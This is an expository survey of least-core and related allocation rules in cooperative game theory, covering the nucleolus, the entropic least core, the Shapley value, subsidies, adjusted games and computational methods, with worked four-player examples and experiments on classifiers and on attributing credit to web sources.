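The last three columns are all least-core allocations. Each gives the useful players a total of 70 and the distractors a total of −20, but a linear-programming solver with no added selection rule gives one distractor 5 and the other −25. The minimum-norm selector, which is the same as the equal-shares selector, gives the two distractors equal amounts but also gives all four useful players the same amount. The nucleolus gives each useful player 7.5 more than they add, so they stay in order of contribution.

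Kera and colleagues do not include the marginal-contribution selector, but a short calculation gives its result. If a useful player leaves the full group, the group loses only what that player adds, because the distractors have already destroyed the bonus. If one distractor leaves, the other still blocks the bonus, so the group loses 5. The reference is therefore (6, 8, 12, 14, 5, 5). The useful players' total payment must rise from 40 to 70, and the distractors' must fall from 10 to −20. The closest allocation that does this adds 7.5 to each useful player's payment and subtracts 15 from each distractor's, which gives exactly the nucleolus.

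The match occurs because, apart from the fixed amounts they add, the useful players are interchangeable, and so are the distractors. Any selector that treats interchangeable players alike and adjusts correctly for fixed amounts must choose the same allocation. The example therefore counts against the minimum norm, but it gives no reason to prefer the nucleolus to marginal contributions.

It also depends on letting players receive less than they could earn alone. Schmeidler's original definition rules this out, and the version without that restriction is strictly called the prenucleolus. Iñarra and colleagues show that the two coincide when separate groups never lose by merging, but that condition fails here. The six players could earn a total of exactly 50 on their own, so the restriction would leave only one possible allocation, (6, 8, 12, 14, 5, 5), which gives both distractors positive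 amounts.

### The entropic least core

Solving one linear program after another is slow, so Kera and colleagues replace the largest excess with a smooth approximation:

η log Σ exp((v(S) − x(S)) / η),

where the sum runs over all M = 2ⁿ − 2 coalitions other than N. The number η > 0 is called the temperature. The sum is at least as large as its largest term and at most M times that term, so the expression exceeds the largest excess by no more than η log M. The allocation that minimises it is the entropic least core. Despite the name, this is always a single allocation, and it may lie slightly outside the least core. Its largest excess is within η log M of ε*.

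As the temperature falls, the entropic least core approaches the nucleolus. At a temperature of 0.1, a coalition with an excess of 2 counts about 22,000 times as much as one with an excess of 1, so large complaints take priority over small ones. In the four-player game, the three coalitions with an excess of 2 contribute a constant amount along the least core. The choice therefore depends mainly on exp((4 − t)/η) and exp((t − 2)/η), the terms for {1, 3} and {2, 3, 4}, whose sum is smallest at t = 3. The general proof uses F. Alvarez's 2000 theorem about exponential penalties.

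The computation starts from equal shares and moves money in small steps. At each step, every coalition has a weight that grows with its excess, and players receive money if the coalitions they belong to have an above-average share of the total weight. Kera and colleagues lower the temperature from 1 to 0.002 in nine stages.

For a 16-player game based on a housing data set, this approximation took 5.4 seconds on average. Solving the successive linear programs took about 36 minutes in half the runs, and the other half hit the one-hour limit. But in that game the approximation was only slightly closer to the nucleolus than to the minimum-norm allocation, with median distances of 0.009 and 0.013. In random six-player games, the corresponding distances were 0.002 and 0.098.

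### Finding and ranking the distractors

To see whether the example generalises, Kera and colleagues generated 60 games with 10 or 14 players, including two or three distractors and as many neutral players. The bonus becomes available when half, three quarters or all of the useful players are present, and each distractor destroys between 25% and 75% of it. They used average precision to measure how well each method separates the distractors from everyone else, with a score of 1 if all the distractors get the lowest payments.

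With every coalition included, the minimum-norm selector and the entropic least core both scored 1. The solver's arbitrary choice scored 0.826 and the Shapley value 0.794. With a random 10% of coalitions, the scores fell to 0.879 for the minimum norm, 0.860 for the entropic least core and 0.546 for the Shapley value.

Another 60 games had two neutral players and equal numbers of distractors and useful players, either four or six of each. The last column below gives the share of distractor pairs that each method ranked correctly by harm.

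| Coalitions used | Method | Finding useful players | Finding distractors | Ranking distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Shapley value | 1.000 | 0.673 | 1.000 |
| All | Solver's choice | 1.000 | 0.761 | 0.373 |
| All | Minimum norm | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| All | Entropic least core | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.633 |
| 50% | Shapley value | 0.845 | 0.654 | 0.593 |
| 50% | Solver's choice | 0.996 | 0.823 | 0.334 |
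| 50% | Minimum norm | 0.995 | 0.974 | 0.092 |
| 50% | Entropic least core | 1.000 | 0.953 | 0.620 |
| 10% | Shapley value | 0.787 | 0.609 | 0.550 |
| 10% | Solver's choice | 0.959 | 0.861 | 0.515 |
| 10% | Minimum norm | 0.961 | 0.891 | 0.473 |
| 10% | Entropic least core | 0.968 | 0.878 | 0.616 |

The entropic least core is no better than the minimum norm at finding distractors, and slightly worse when some coalitions are missing. It ranks them better, but ties count as mistakes, which penalises any method that pays distractors equally. The Shapley value ranks them perfectly when it can use every coalition, but it gives only 21% of them a negative payment. It would suit someone who already knows which players are harmful and wants to know which is worst.

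The six-player example helps explain why sampling makes distractors harder to find. Only one of its 62 coalitions earns the bonus. If a sample includes every coalition except that one, the least core is the single allocation (6, 8, 12, 14, 5, 5), and both distractors look helpful.

Outside these purpose-built games, the choice of selector mattered less. In one test, an image classifier learned from pictures with a red marker on every dog and 30% of the cats. Across 100 cat pictures with the marker, the entropic least core and the solver's arbitrary choice each gave the marker negative credit in 67, and the Shapley value did so in 31. Since both selectors did equally well, the improvement came from using the least core. In another test, on emails with some deliberately wrong labels, the Shapley value was best at finding the errors, with an average precision of 0.456 against 0.274 for the entropic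 least core. Kera and colleagues point out that a wrong label usually does harm in every context, so it is not a contextual distractor.

### Is the rule too hard to explain?

Iñarra and colleagues, who favour the nucleolus, call it "hard to define and analyze". They also describe how people followed it for centuries without knowing the principle. The Talmud divides an estate among creditors who claim 100, 200 and 300. If the estate is 100, they get equal amounts. If it is 300, each gets half their claim. If it is 200, they get 50, 75 and 75, a division that scholars have attributed to a copying error. In 1985 Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler proved that each division is the nucleolus of a game. In that game, a coalition's worth is whatever remains of the estate after everyone else's claims have been paid in full, or zero if nothing remains.

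The creditors' division also has a simple explanation. In any pair, each creditor concedes to the other whatever part of their combined payment they do not claim, and the two split the rest equally. When the estate is 200, the first two creditors get 125 between them. The first claims only 100, so concedes 25 to the second, and they split the other 100, giving 50 and 75. The four-player game has a short explanation as well, since players 1 and 2 divide their 4 so that {1, 3} and {2, 3, 4} have equal complaints. Larger games may need many rounds, and few players could follow them all.

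Even players who can follow the steps may not accept the order of priority. Maschler and colleagues imagine an arbitrator who helps the coalitions with the largest complaints as much as possible before turning to those with the next largest. Sudhölter and Peleg (1998), in *Nucleoli as maximizers of collective satisfaction functions*, quote Maschler's later doubts about this story, including his remark that "it is the lexicographic order that is hard to motivate". Under that order, reducing the largest excess from 2 to 1.99 justifies raising any number of other excesses from 0 to 1.9.

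Sudhölter and Peleg try to justify the nucleolus by comparing allocations as economists compare income distributions. One allocation is better than another if its k worst-treated coalitions are together at least as well off for every k, and better off for some k. No allocation is better than the nucleolus in this sense, but the nucleolus is not better than every other allocation. In the four-player game, for example, it is not better than (2.5, 1.5, 4, 4). The best-treated coalition, {1, 4}, gets 7 more than its worth at the nucleolus and 6.5 more at (2.5, 1.5, 4, 4). The amounts that the 14 coalitions get above their worth add up to the same total at every allocation, so the other 13 coalitions are together better off at (2.5, 1.5, 4, 4).

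### Complaints that nobody may press

The cost-of-leaving argument supports the first round of the nucleolus but not the later ones, because all least-core allocations are stable at the same fixed costs. Whether {1, 3} could gain 1 or 1.5 by leaving makes no difference to stability. The second round therefore gives weight to complaints that don't affect whether the group holds together.

A defender of the later rounds can reply that they protect against errors in the estimates. With a leaving cost of 2, the pair {1, 3} would leave (2, 2, 4, 4) if it could earn slightly more than the estimated 8, but it would leave (3, 1, 4, 4) only if it could earn more than 9. This protection is partial, because {3, 4}, {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 4} have no margin at either allocation, and slightly underestimating what any of them could earn would be enough to break up the group.

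In the four-player game, the nucleolus is the midpoint of the least core. In general, however, the shape of the set of acceptable allocations does not determine the nucleolus. *The Lexicographic Kernel of a Cooperative Game* makes this point when comparing the nucleolus with a related rule that does depend only on that shape. Two groups with the same set of acceptable allocations could therefore have different nucleoli, because the nucleolus can also depend on coalitions that rule out none of those allocations.

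If the later rounds do not affect stability, the case for them must rest on fairness. Iñarra and colleagues compare the nucleolus to John Rawls's principle of giving priority to the worst off, applied to coalitions instead of people. Choosing the nucleolus over an outside reference therefore still relies on a judgment, that coalitions have a claim to equal treatment. A player who gets 1 while another gets 3 may not find this division more neutral than equal shares.

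The result also depends on how the group measures a complaint. If the four players measure excess per member from the start, {1, 3} and {2, 3, 4} have equal excesses of 0.35 per member after the second round, and the nucleolus becomes (3.05, 0.45, 4.25, 4.25). If they measure it as a share of each coalition's worth, the same two coalitions each fall about 11% short, and the result is (3.11, 0.89, 4, 4). Player 2 can therefore get 1, 0.89 or 0.45 without anyone proposing a reference allocation.

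## Alternatives to minimal violation: the Shapley value, subsidies and adjusted games

The least core and its variants start from the coalitions with the most to gain by leaving. That makes sense if the group might break up. But co-authors sharing the royalties on a finished book can no longer leave the project, and may care more about who contributed what. Other groups have a sponsor who would pay them to stay together, and some would earn more by splitting up.

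### The Shapley value

The Shapley value pays each player the amount they add on joining, averaged over all the orders in which the players could arrive. If the players in the four-player game arrive in the order 3, 4, 1, 2, they add 0, 10, 1 and 1. Each player is equally likely to arrive first, second, third or last, so a player's Shapley value is the mean of their average contributions in those four positions.

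| Player | Adds on average if first | If second | If third | If last | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.67 | 7 | 2 | 2.92 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 10.33 | 2 | 4.58 |
| 4 | 0 | 3.33 | 7.67 | 2 | 3.25 |

Players 1, 2 and 4 receive 7.42 between them and could earn 10, so they could gain 2.58 by leaving. In the least core, no coalition can gain more than 2.

The usual defence of the Shapley value is that no other rule satisfies all four of its axioms. Linearity, the axiom about sums of games, is the hardest to justify, because it seems to commit the players to a view about games they will never play. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) weakens this objection by showing that the Shapley value is still the only rule that satisfies the axioms when they are applied only to the game itself, its subgames and the games built from these by addition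 and subtraction.

Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, makes a better case by replacing linearity with strong monotonicity. This condition requires that a player's payment not fall if the player's contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same. The Shapley value is the only rule that meets this condition, divides exactly v(N) and treats interchangeable players alike. Strong monotonicity also implies that a player's payment depends only on what that player adds to each coalition.

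Unlike the Shapley value, the least core can cut a player's payment even when that player contributes as much as before. In the three-player game, where the pairs earn 10, 9 and 8 and all three earn 12, suppose that players 1 and 2 learn to work better together, so that their pair earns 13 and the whole group earns 15. Player 3 still adds the same amount to every coalition, so player 3's Shapley value stays at 3.5, but the least core cuts player 3's payment from 3 to 2. This will seem unfair to someone who thinks pay should reward contribution, but it helps keep the group together, because players 1 and 2 can now earn 13 by themselves and would gain by leaving if player 3 received more than 2.

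In practice, people may choose either the least core or an alternative. *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (2026) uses the least core to set payments for creators whose work goes into AI-generated content, so that no group of creators is systematically underpaid.

Paying players as they arrive also causes a problem, because they may gain by waiting. In the four-player game, player 3 gets nothing for joining first, but could expect an average of 6.11 across the other three positions by letting someone else in first. Lim (2026), in *Stable Allocations, Unstable Payment Paths*, proves that some player gains by waiting in every convex game, except when each player adds the same amount no matter when they join. This is a reason not to pay people on arrival, but it isn't an objection to the final division. Lim also shows that a group can reach any division of v(N) through a schedule of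 payments that gives nobody a reason to wait, as long as players can sometimes be asked to pay in.

In a convex game, the Shapley value lies in the core, so a group can reward average contributions without giving anyone a reason to leave. Aumann and Shapley (1970), in *Values of Non-Atomic Games, IV*, find that in certain games with a continuum of players, the core is a single outcome and equals the value. The Shapley value conflicts most with stability in groups like the four-player one, where a player can add a lot to a small coalition and little to a large one.

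### When the Shapley value must exceed the least core

The Shapley value is a semivalue, a rule that averages a player's contributions to coalitions using weights that depend on the coalition's size. *Seeing Through Distractions* shows when a semivalue must give a player more than every least-core allocation does.

Let r_k be the average amount that player i adds to coalitions of k other players, and let w_k be the weight on that size. The semivalue is Σw_k r_k. In the least core, the players other than i must receive at least their joint worth minus ε*, so player i can receive at most the marginal contribution m_i plus ε*. Therefore

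semivalue − x_i ≥ Σw_k r_k − m_i − ε*

at every least-core allocation. For player 3 in the four-player game, the right side is 4.58 − 2 − 2 = 0.58, so the Shapley value must pay player 3 at least 0.58 more than the least core. For player 4 it is −0.75, which guarantees nothing, and the Shapley value in fact pays player 4 less.

The paper's main theorem applies this argument to contextual distractors, which it defines as players that lower the total when they join all the others. It assumes that a distractor's average contribution never rises with the size of the coalition it joins. Suppose there are nine other players, and the distractor adds more than 2 on average to coalitions of up to five of them but lowers the total by at least 1 when it joins all nine. The Shapley value puts six tenths of its weight on coalitions of zero to five players, so it gives the distractor at least 0.6 × (2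 + 1) − ε* = 1.8 − ε* more than the least core does. If ε* is 1.8 or more, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the Shapley value gives the distractor more than the least core does.

A second result is that moving weight towards larger coalitions lowers the credit the semivalue gives the distractor. A semivalue with all its weight on the largest coalition would return the marginal contribution. The researchers don't recommend going that far, because the rule would then ignore any help the distractor gives to smaller coalitions.

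They tested these predictions on two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. They divided pictures into patches, treated each patch as a player, and used the classifier's score for the correct label as the worth of a set of visible patches. In the first experiment, the distractor was again a red marker linked to dogs. They selected cat pictures in which the marker raised the cat score when little of the cat was visible and lowered it when a lot was visible. The table shows the average credit for each patch the marker covered. The Banzhaf value is a semivalue that gives every coalition the same weight.

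| Classifier | Least core | Banzhaf value | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.041 | 0.076 | 0.220 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.221 | 0.355 | 0.419 |

Changing the weights had the predicted effect. When the researchers built coalitions by including each patch with 20% probability, the semivalue gave the ResNet-50 marker 0.457 more credit than the least core did. At 80%, it gave the marker 0.145 less.

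The second experiment used ordinary photographs with distracting regions, such as the fire on a stove. In one partly hidden picture, adding the fire lowered the stove score from 9.00 to 7.80. The fire's Shapley value was still 3.60, compared with a least-core credit of 0.85. The Shapley value was higher than the least-core credit for 82.5% of the 354 distracting regions tested with ResNet-50 and 80.6% of the 108 tested with ViT-B/16. For randomly placed regions of similar size, it was higher in only 33.1% and 40.5% of cases.

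These results support the theorem's explanation but give little evidence of how often the problem occurs, because the researchers chose regions that help in weak contexts and hurt in strong ones. They also computed the least core from a sample of coalitions. Giving a region less credit is not always better, either. The fire does help the classifier recognise a stove when little else is visible, and an average is the right measure for someone who wants to know how much it helps across contexts.

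### Paying the group to stay together

A sponsor who wants the players to cooperate could add money instead of asking them to accept a shortfall. Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues (2009), in *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games*, define the cost of stability as the smallest sufficient subsidy, paid only if all the players stay. To find it, choose the payments p_i and the subsidy Δ together:

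minimise Δ
subject to p(N) = v(N) + Δ, Δ ≥ 0,
and p(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S.

In the four-player game, the cost of stability is 3, which allows payments such as (3, 2, 5, 5). When any two of three players can take a prize of 1, each player needs 0.5. These payments total 1.5, so the cost of stability is 0.5.

When the core is empty, the cost of stability is always n times the per-member least-core value δ*. The proof, which Meir and *Algorithmic Solutions for Maximizing Shareable Costs* both give, has two halves:

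1. Suppose that a subsidy of Δ allows payments p that satisfy every coalition. Take Δ/n away from each player. The payments now add up to v(N), and a coalition S is short by at most |S|Δ/n, or Δ/n per member. So δ* is at most Δ/n.
2. Start from a per-member least-core allocation and add δ* to each player's payment. Every coalition now receives at least its worth, and the total has risen by nδ*. So the cost of stability is at most nδ*.

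The per-member least core therefore amounts to stable payments that the players finance themselves through an equal tax. Suppose an authority collects 0.75 from each of the four players and pays the total of 3 back to the group if everyone stays. The players receive (3, 2, 5, 5) before tax and (2.25, 1.25, 4.25, 4.25) after it. If players 3 and 4 leave, they earn 10, pay 1.5 in tax and keep 8.5, the same as if they stay. The scheme works only if players who leave still have to pay the tax, which a government can arrange more easily than a club can.

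The tax can differ between players, as in the extended core, which Bejan and Gómez proposed in 2009. *On extensions of the core and the anticore of transferable utility games* describes this set as containing every allocation that the smallest possible total tax can support. Taxing only players 1, 3 and 4, by 1 each, turns (3, 2, 5, 5) into (2, 2, 4, 4), a least-core allocation. Meir conjectured that whenever the core is empty, every least-core allocation belongs to the extended core, and verified this for two and three players. The conjecture also holds in the four-player game.

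The Shapley value belongs to the extended core in this game too. If a sponsor topped it up by about (0.08, 0.75, 0.42, 1.75), a total of 3, no coalition would gain by leaving. The group could then reward players for their average contributions and remain stable, with no larger subsidy than it would need starting from the least core. Equal shares would require a larger subsidy, because players 1 and 2 would start with 6 between them and players 3 and 4 need 10, bringing the total to at least 16.

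A subsidy makes sense only if the sponsor gains at least as much as the subsidy from keeping the group together, and the subsidy needed can be very large. Bachrach and colleagues show that if separate groups never lose by merging, the cost of stability is at most (√n − 1) times v(N), the amount the whole group earns, and that some games come close to this limit. For 100 players, the limit is nine times v(N). If the players are also interchangeable, the cost of stability is never more than v(N).

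### Lowering some worths more than others

The least core subtracts the same ε from the worth of every coalition, even though many coalitions have nothing to gain by leaving. Garcia-Segador, Grabisch and colleagues (2026), in *On the closest balanced game*, allow a different reduction for each coalition. Among the reductions that produce a non-empty core, they choose those with the smallest sum of squares. The core of the adjusted game is the least-square core.

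They prove that, at any allocation x in this core, the adjusted worth of a coalition S is the smaller of v(S) and x(S). The method therefore lowers a coalition's worth only if the coalition could gain by leaving, and then by exactly that gain. Minimising the sum of the squared positive excesses is enough to find the allocation.

In the three-player game, the excesses of the pairs always add to 3. The sum of their squares is smallest when each excess is 1, so the answer is (5, 4, 3), as in the least core. The L₁-center, which *On extensions of the core and the anticore* also discusses, minimises the sum of the sizes of all the excesses without squaring them, so (4, 3, 5) is also a solution, even though players 1 and 2 could gain 3 there and the other pairs nothing.

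The two methods differ in the four-player game. When the sum of squared positive excesses is at its minimum, the positive excesses of the coalitions containing a given player must add up to the same total for every player. Otherwise, moving a little money from a player with a lower total to one with a higher total would reduce the sum of squares. The allocation (2.75, 1, 4.5, 3.75) meets this condition, with a total of 5 for each player.

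| Coalition | Reduction in the least core | Reduction in the least-square core |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 4} | 2 | 2.5 |
| {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4} | 2 | 1.75 |
| {1, 3} and {2, 3, 4} | 2 | 0.75 |
| All others | 2 | 0 |

The squared reductions in the last column add up to 13.5. Within the least core, the lowest sum of squared positive excesses is 14, at the nucleolus, (3, 1, 4, 4). The least-square core has a lower sum, but its largest excess is 2.5 rather than 2, so players 1, 2 and 4 will leave if leaving costs a flat 2.

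The method is easiest to defend when the worths are uncertain estimates. If their errors are independent, normally distributed and of similar size, the adjusted worths are the most likely true ones, given that the real game has a core. Garcia-Segador and colleagues also allow weights, which a group could use to protect the estimates it trusts most. But if players 1, 2 and 4 really can earn 10, they can still do so after their worth is adjusted to 7.5. The least-square core is usually a single allocation. In simulations this became more common as the number of players grew, so large groups would seldom need a separate rule for choosing one.

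Another way to adjust a game is to ignore coalitions that could not organise a departure. Meir considers games in which only groups of up to k players can leave. If k is 2 in the four-player game, the allocation (1, 1, 7, 3) is stable without a subsidy or a charge for leaving.

### Letting the group split

Garcia-Segador and colleagues illustrate their method with four companies that earn 32, 25, 27 and 16 separately and 100 together. The core is empty, and the least-square core pays them 22.26, 32.64, 29.89 and 15.21. The least core, with ε* = 10, pays 22 to company 1. Under either rule, company 1 receives about 10 less than it could earn alone.

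A better solution is for company 1 to work alone. It earns 32 and companies 2, 3 and 4 earn 88 together, for a total of 120, which is 20 more than all four would earn together. If the three partners divide the 88 into 33, 35 and 20, every company gets more than in the least-square core, and no set of companies can gain by regrouping. The cost of stability for all four is also 20, so a sponsor would have to pay the companies as much to stay together as they could gain by splitting up.

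Bachrach and colleagues call the set of such arrangements the CS-core. The players divide into separate coalitions, each coalition shares out its own worth, and no set of players, even one drawn from several of these coalitions, could do better by forming its own. Bachrach and colleagues suggest that splitting is natural when there are several identical tasks, since the grand coalition would complete only one of them.

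If the grand coalition earns at least as much as every possible split, however, splitting cannot produce a stable arrangement when the core is empty. Suppose a split were stable. Its payments would have to total at least v(N), or all the players could gain by merging. The split earns no more than v(N), so the payments would add up to exactly v(N) and satisfy every coalition. They would then be a core allocation, which contradicts the core being empty.

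The four-player game is of this type. Its best split leaves out player 2 and earns 11, giving up 1. Players 1, 3 and 4 can divide the 11 so that none of them gains by leaving alone or in a pair, for example as 1, 8 and 2. But any such division gives player 1 at most 1 and player 4 at most 3. Player 2, who has nothing, could join those two and earn 10 with them, so the three would gain at least 6 in total. The three-player agreement therefore leaves a much larger gain from defecting than the least core does.

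*Cooperative Integer Programming Games* (2026) looks for ways to divide the players into coalitions that each have a non-empty core. In one of its examples, two players earn 1,365 together and each gets 12.5 more than alone, whether they use the Shapley value or the nucleolus. But a core within each coalition protects it only against departures by its own members, so outsiders like player 2 can still make them offers. Ruling those out takes a binding contract or some other barrier. If players 1, 3 and 4 can sign a binding contract worth 11, there must be a reason why all four could not sign one worth 12. A good reason might be that three people can agree more easily than four, and that the difference is worth more than 1.

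The players could also change coalitions from one period to the next. The coalitions active at any moment form a split of the players, so in the four-player game the players forgo at least 1 in every period in which the four do not all work together. They cannot carry out the schedule that earns 15 by using {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} and {3, 4} half the time each by taking turns. Player 3 is free only while {1, 2, 4} is working and player 4 only while {1, 2, 3} is working, so the two are never free together to form {3, 4}. The schedule requires coalitions that can run at half strength on half of each member's effort. Where that is possible, it earns the extra 3 that a sponsor would otherwise have to provide.

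When any two of three players can take a prize of 1, the players can take turns being left out without losing any money, because the third player adds nothing to the prize. If each pair splits the prize equally, each player gets a third on average. They still have to trust one another to keep to the rota, since the player left out can always offer one of the other two more than half.

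## Whether a least-core allocation can be computed

The four-player game has 14 coalitions besides the grand coalition, few enough to check by hand. With 20 players there are more than a million, and with 50 about 10¹⁵. The linear program for the least core has a condition for each of these coalitions, so for a large group it is too long to write down.

Finding the worth of a single coalition can also be hard. In the electricity study by Karaca and colleagues, it requires solving an optimisation problem with yes-or-no variables, and such problems are hard in general. With six areas, each problem took about 23 seconds. At that rate, finding the worth of every possible coalition among 20 areas would take about nine months.

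If nothing links one coalition's worth to another's, an exact method has to check every coalition, because any coalition it skipped might be worth enough to raise ε*. A faster method has to use some structure in the worths, or it may be wrong about some coalitions.

### What the hardness results cover

In a weighted voting game, each player has a weight, and a coalition earns 1 if its members' weights add up to at least a given threshold and 0 otherwise. The weights and threshold are a short description of the whole game, but Elkind, Goldberg and colleagues prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Weighted Voting Games* that finding a least-core allocation is NP-hard. If a method could find one for every such game in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length, it could also be used to solve a large family of problems in polynomial time, which most computer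 scientists believe is impossible.

The proof starts from one of these problems, deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. If the numbers add up to 2K, each number becomes the weight of one player, an extra player has weight K, and the threshold is K.

If an equal split exists, the two groups and the extra player are three separate winning coalitions that share a total of 1, so one of them gets at most a third, and ε* is at least 2/3. Paying everyone in proportion to their weight gives every winning coalition at least a third, so ε* is exactly 2/3. If no equal split exists, every winning coalition of the original players has more weight than it needs to win. Moving a small amount of pay from the original players to the extra player then leaves every winning coalition with more than a third, so ε* is below 2/3. Anyone who can compute ε* can therefore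 tell whether the numbers split equally. For example, 1, 2 and 3 split equally, and their game has ε* = 2/3. For 2, 2 and 2, which have no equal split, the best payments are 0.2 to each original player and 0.4 to the extra player, which give ε* = 0.6.

Not every question about these games is hard.

| Question about a weighted voting game | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Is the core empty? | Easy: it is empty unless some player belongs to every winning coalition |
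| What is the nucleolus if the core is non-empty? | Easy: those indispensable players share the 1 equally |
| Can some allocation keep every excess down to a given ε? | NP-hard |
| Is a given allocation in the least core? | NP-hard |
| Does the nucleolus pay a given player zero? | At least as hard as the hardest problems of a closely related type (coNP-hard) |

The hardness results concern the worst case and depend on weights with many digits. Elkind and colleagues show that all their core and least-core problems are easy when the weights are at most polynomial in the number of players. A council of 50 members whose weights are all below 1,000 can therefore compute its least core. For larger weights, they give a fast method for approximating ε* as closely as desired.

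Small weights make the computation easier because the coalition with the most to gain by leaving is the one with the smallest total payoff among those whose weights reach the threshold. Finding it is a version of the knapsack problem, which can be solved quickly when the weights are small.

### Constraint generation

Most coalitions have no effect on the answer. In the four-player game, {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} and {3, 4} are enough to determine ε*. Constraint generation looks for such coalitions one at a time. The steps below are for the version that Karaca and colleagues use, in which payments and ε cannot be negative.

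1. Start with a short list of coalitions, or none.
2. Find the smallest ε that satisfies the coalitions on the list. Among the allocations that achieve it, take the one closest to the reference.
3. Find the coalition with the largest excess at that allocation.
4. If this excess equals ε, stop. Otherwise, add the coalition to the list and return to step 2.

When the core is empty, ε* lies between the ε from step 2 and the excess from step 3. The ε from step 2 is at most ε* because step 2 imposes only some of the conditions. Every allocation has a largest excess of at least ε*, so the excess from step 3 is an upper bound. When the two are equal, the allocation is in the least core. It is also the least-core allocation closest to the reference, because it is the closest in the set used in step 2, which contains the whole least core. The procedure must end because each round adds a new coalition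 and there are finitely many.

Here it is for the four-player game, with equal shares as the reference and an empty list at the start.

| Round | Coalitions on the list | ε | Allocation | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0 | (3, 3, 3, 3) | 4, for {3, 4} |
| 2 | {3, 4} | 0 | (1, 1, 5, 5) | 3, for {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 4} |
| 3 | {3, 4}, {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} | 2 | (2, 2, 4, 4) | 2 |

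Two coalitions tie in the second round, and adding both saves a round. The lower and upper bounds on ε* narrow from 0 and 4 to 0 and 3, then meet at 2.

A group that uses marginal contributions as the reference already knows the worths of the four trios, because it needs them to compute the contributions. If the list starts with the trios, the first round gives an ε of 1.25 at (3.25, 2.25, 3.25, 3.25), where {3, 4} has an excess of 3.5. Adding that pair raises ε to 2 at (2.5, 1.5, 4, 4). No coalition has an excess above 2 there, so two rounds are enough.

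Doing this by hand saves no work, because step 3 still requires checking all 14 coalitions. The method saves work only if the worst coalition can be found without listing them all. Karaca and colleagues treat each area's membership as another yes-or-no variable in the market problem, so that the solver chooses the coalition and its use of the power lines together. They then solve one hard problem per round instead of one per coalition. This does not work for savings divided after the wind is known, because each coalition's worth then comes from running several markets in sequence, which no single optimisation problem describes.

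A least-core allocation can be computed in polynomial time whenever the search for a coalition whose condition fails can be, because a related algorithm, the ellipsoid method, needs only a polynomial number of these searches. Constraint generation has no such guarantee and could list every coalition, but *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* prefers it because the ellipsoid method is inefficient in practice.

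### Timings for six electricity areas

Karaca and colleagues timed how long a desktop computer took to calculate four divisions of the savings in their six-area system. The times exclude the 55 seconds needed to find the total saving, which every method requires.

| Division | Work required | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Selector with marginal contributions | Six worths for the contributions, then one round | 119.7 + 84.8 = 204.5 |
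| Selector with equal shares | Four rounds | 150.4 |
| Shapley value | All 56 remaining worths | 1,264.6 |
| Nucleolus | The same 56 worths, then 15 linear programs | 1,266.2 |

The selector was six to eight times as fast as the other two rules. For the nucleolus, computing coalition worths took nearly all the time, and the 15 linear programs added less than two seconds. Constraint generation could also avoid computing every worth for the nucleolus, but it would have to run separately for each of the 15 programs.

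Each extra area doubles the number of coalitions, so the advantage should grow with the size of the system as long as the number of rounds stays small. The timings do not establish this, and they come from a case with a non-empty core, where the algorithm only had to find a stable allocation close to the reference, with ε equal to zero. With an empty core, the algorithm could need more rounds because it would also have to find the coalitions that determine ε*.

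### Sampling coalitions at random

If there is no efficient way to find the worst coalition, step 3 can examine a random sample instead. Suppose that, at the current allocation, at least a share δ of all coalitions have an excess above the current ε. The chance that m random draws miss all of them is at most (1 − δ)^m. If the procedure runs for at most T rounds, then

m ≥ ln(T/γ) / δ

draws per round keep the chance of ever making this mistake below γ. For δ = 1%, γ = 5% and 100 rounds, about 760 draws per round are enough, however many players there are.

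With probability 95%, the final allocation then leaves at least 99% of coalitions with an excess no greater than ε*. The guarantee sets no limit on how much the remaining coalitions, up to about 43 million of them for 32 players, could gain by leaving. This is a serious gap because the rule is supposed to control the largest excess, and one coalition with enough to gain can break up the group.

Uniform sampling also rarely picks small coalitions. With 32 players, only about one draw in nine million is a pair, yet two people may find it easier to organise a departure than sixteen would. A group that worries about pairs can draw them more often, because the guarantee holds for any sampling distribution, but the 99% then refers to coalitions drawn from that distribution.

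The earlier method of Yan and Procaccia draws all its coalitions at once and solves a single linear program. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it needs about n/δ² draws, while the ellipsoid method with random search needs about n²/δ. The ellipsoid method therefore needs fewer draws only when the guarantee is strict, with δ below 1/n.

Gemp, Mao and colleagues (2024) avoid linear programs in *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling*. Their simplest algorithm takes a target ε and starts from equal shares. When a coalition's payment is too low, the algorithm divides the shortfall equally among its members, then moves to the nearest set of non-negative payments with the right total. With a target of 2 in the four-player game, players 3 and 4 start with 6 between them and need 8. Each gets 1 more, which raises the total to 14, so everyone then gives up 0.5, and the payments become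 (2.5, 2.5, 3.5, 3.5). Repeating this for each coalition in turn leads towards an allocation that meets the target, if one exists. Another of their algorithms adjusts ε along with the payments, so it doesn't need a target in advance.

### Credit for web sources

When a language model answers a question from several web pages, its operator may want to share any revenue with the pages' creators. *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* treats each document as a player. A set of documents is worth 1 if the model can answer the question correctly from those documents alone, and 0 otherwise. Finding a set's worth takes two calls to the model, one to answer the question and one to grade the answer.

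The researchers used Gemini 3 Flash and two collections of questions, each with 32 games. Each question came with 10 or 32 documents, which included "gold" documents that contain the answer, evidence documents that give it only when combined, and irrelevant ones. In the existing collection, BrowseComp-Plus, only 64% of the gold documents led to a correct answer on their own, so the researchers had another model write a second collection in which every gold document led to one.

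Thirty-two documents form about four billion coalitions, too many to check. The researchers instead tested each allocation on 4,096 random coalitions they had set aside, and recorded the 99th percentile of the excess. They chose this over the maximum because one wrongly graded answer can produce an excess of 1. The figures for 32 documents may therefore understate the largest excess.

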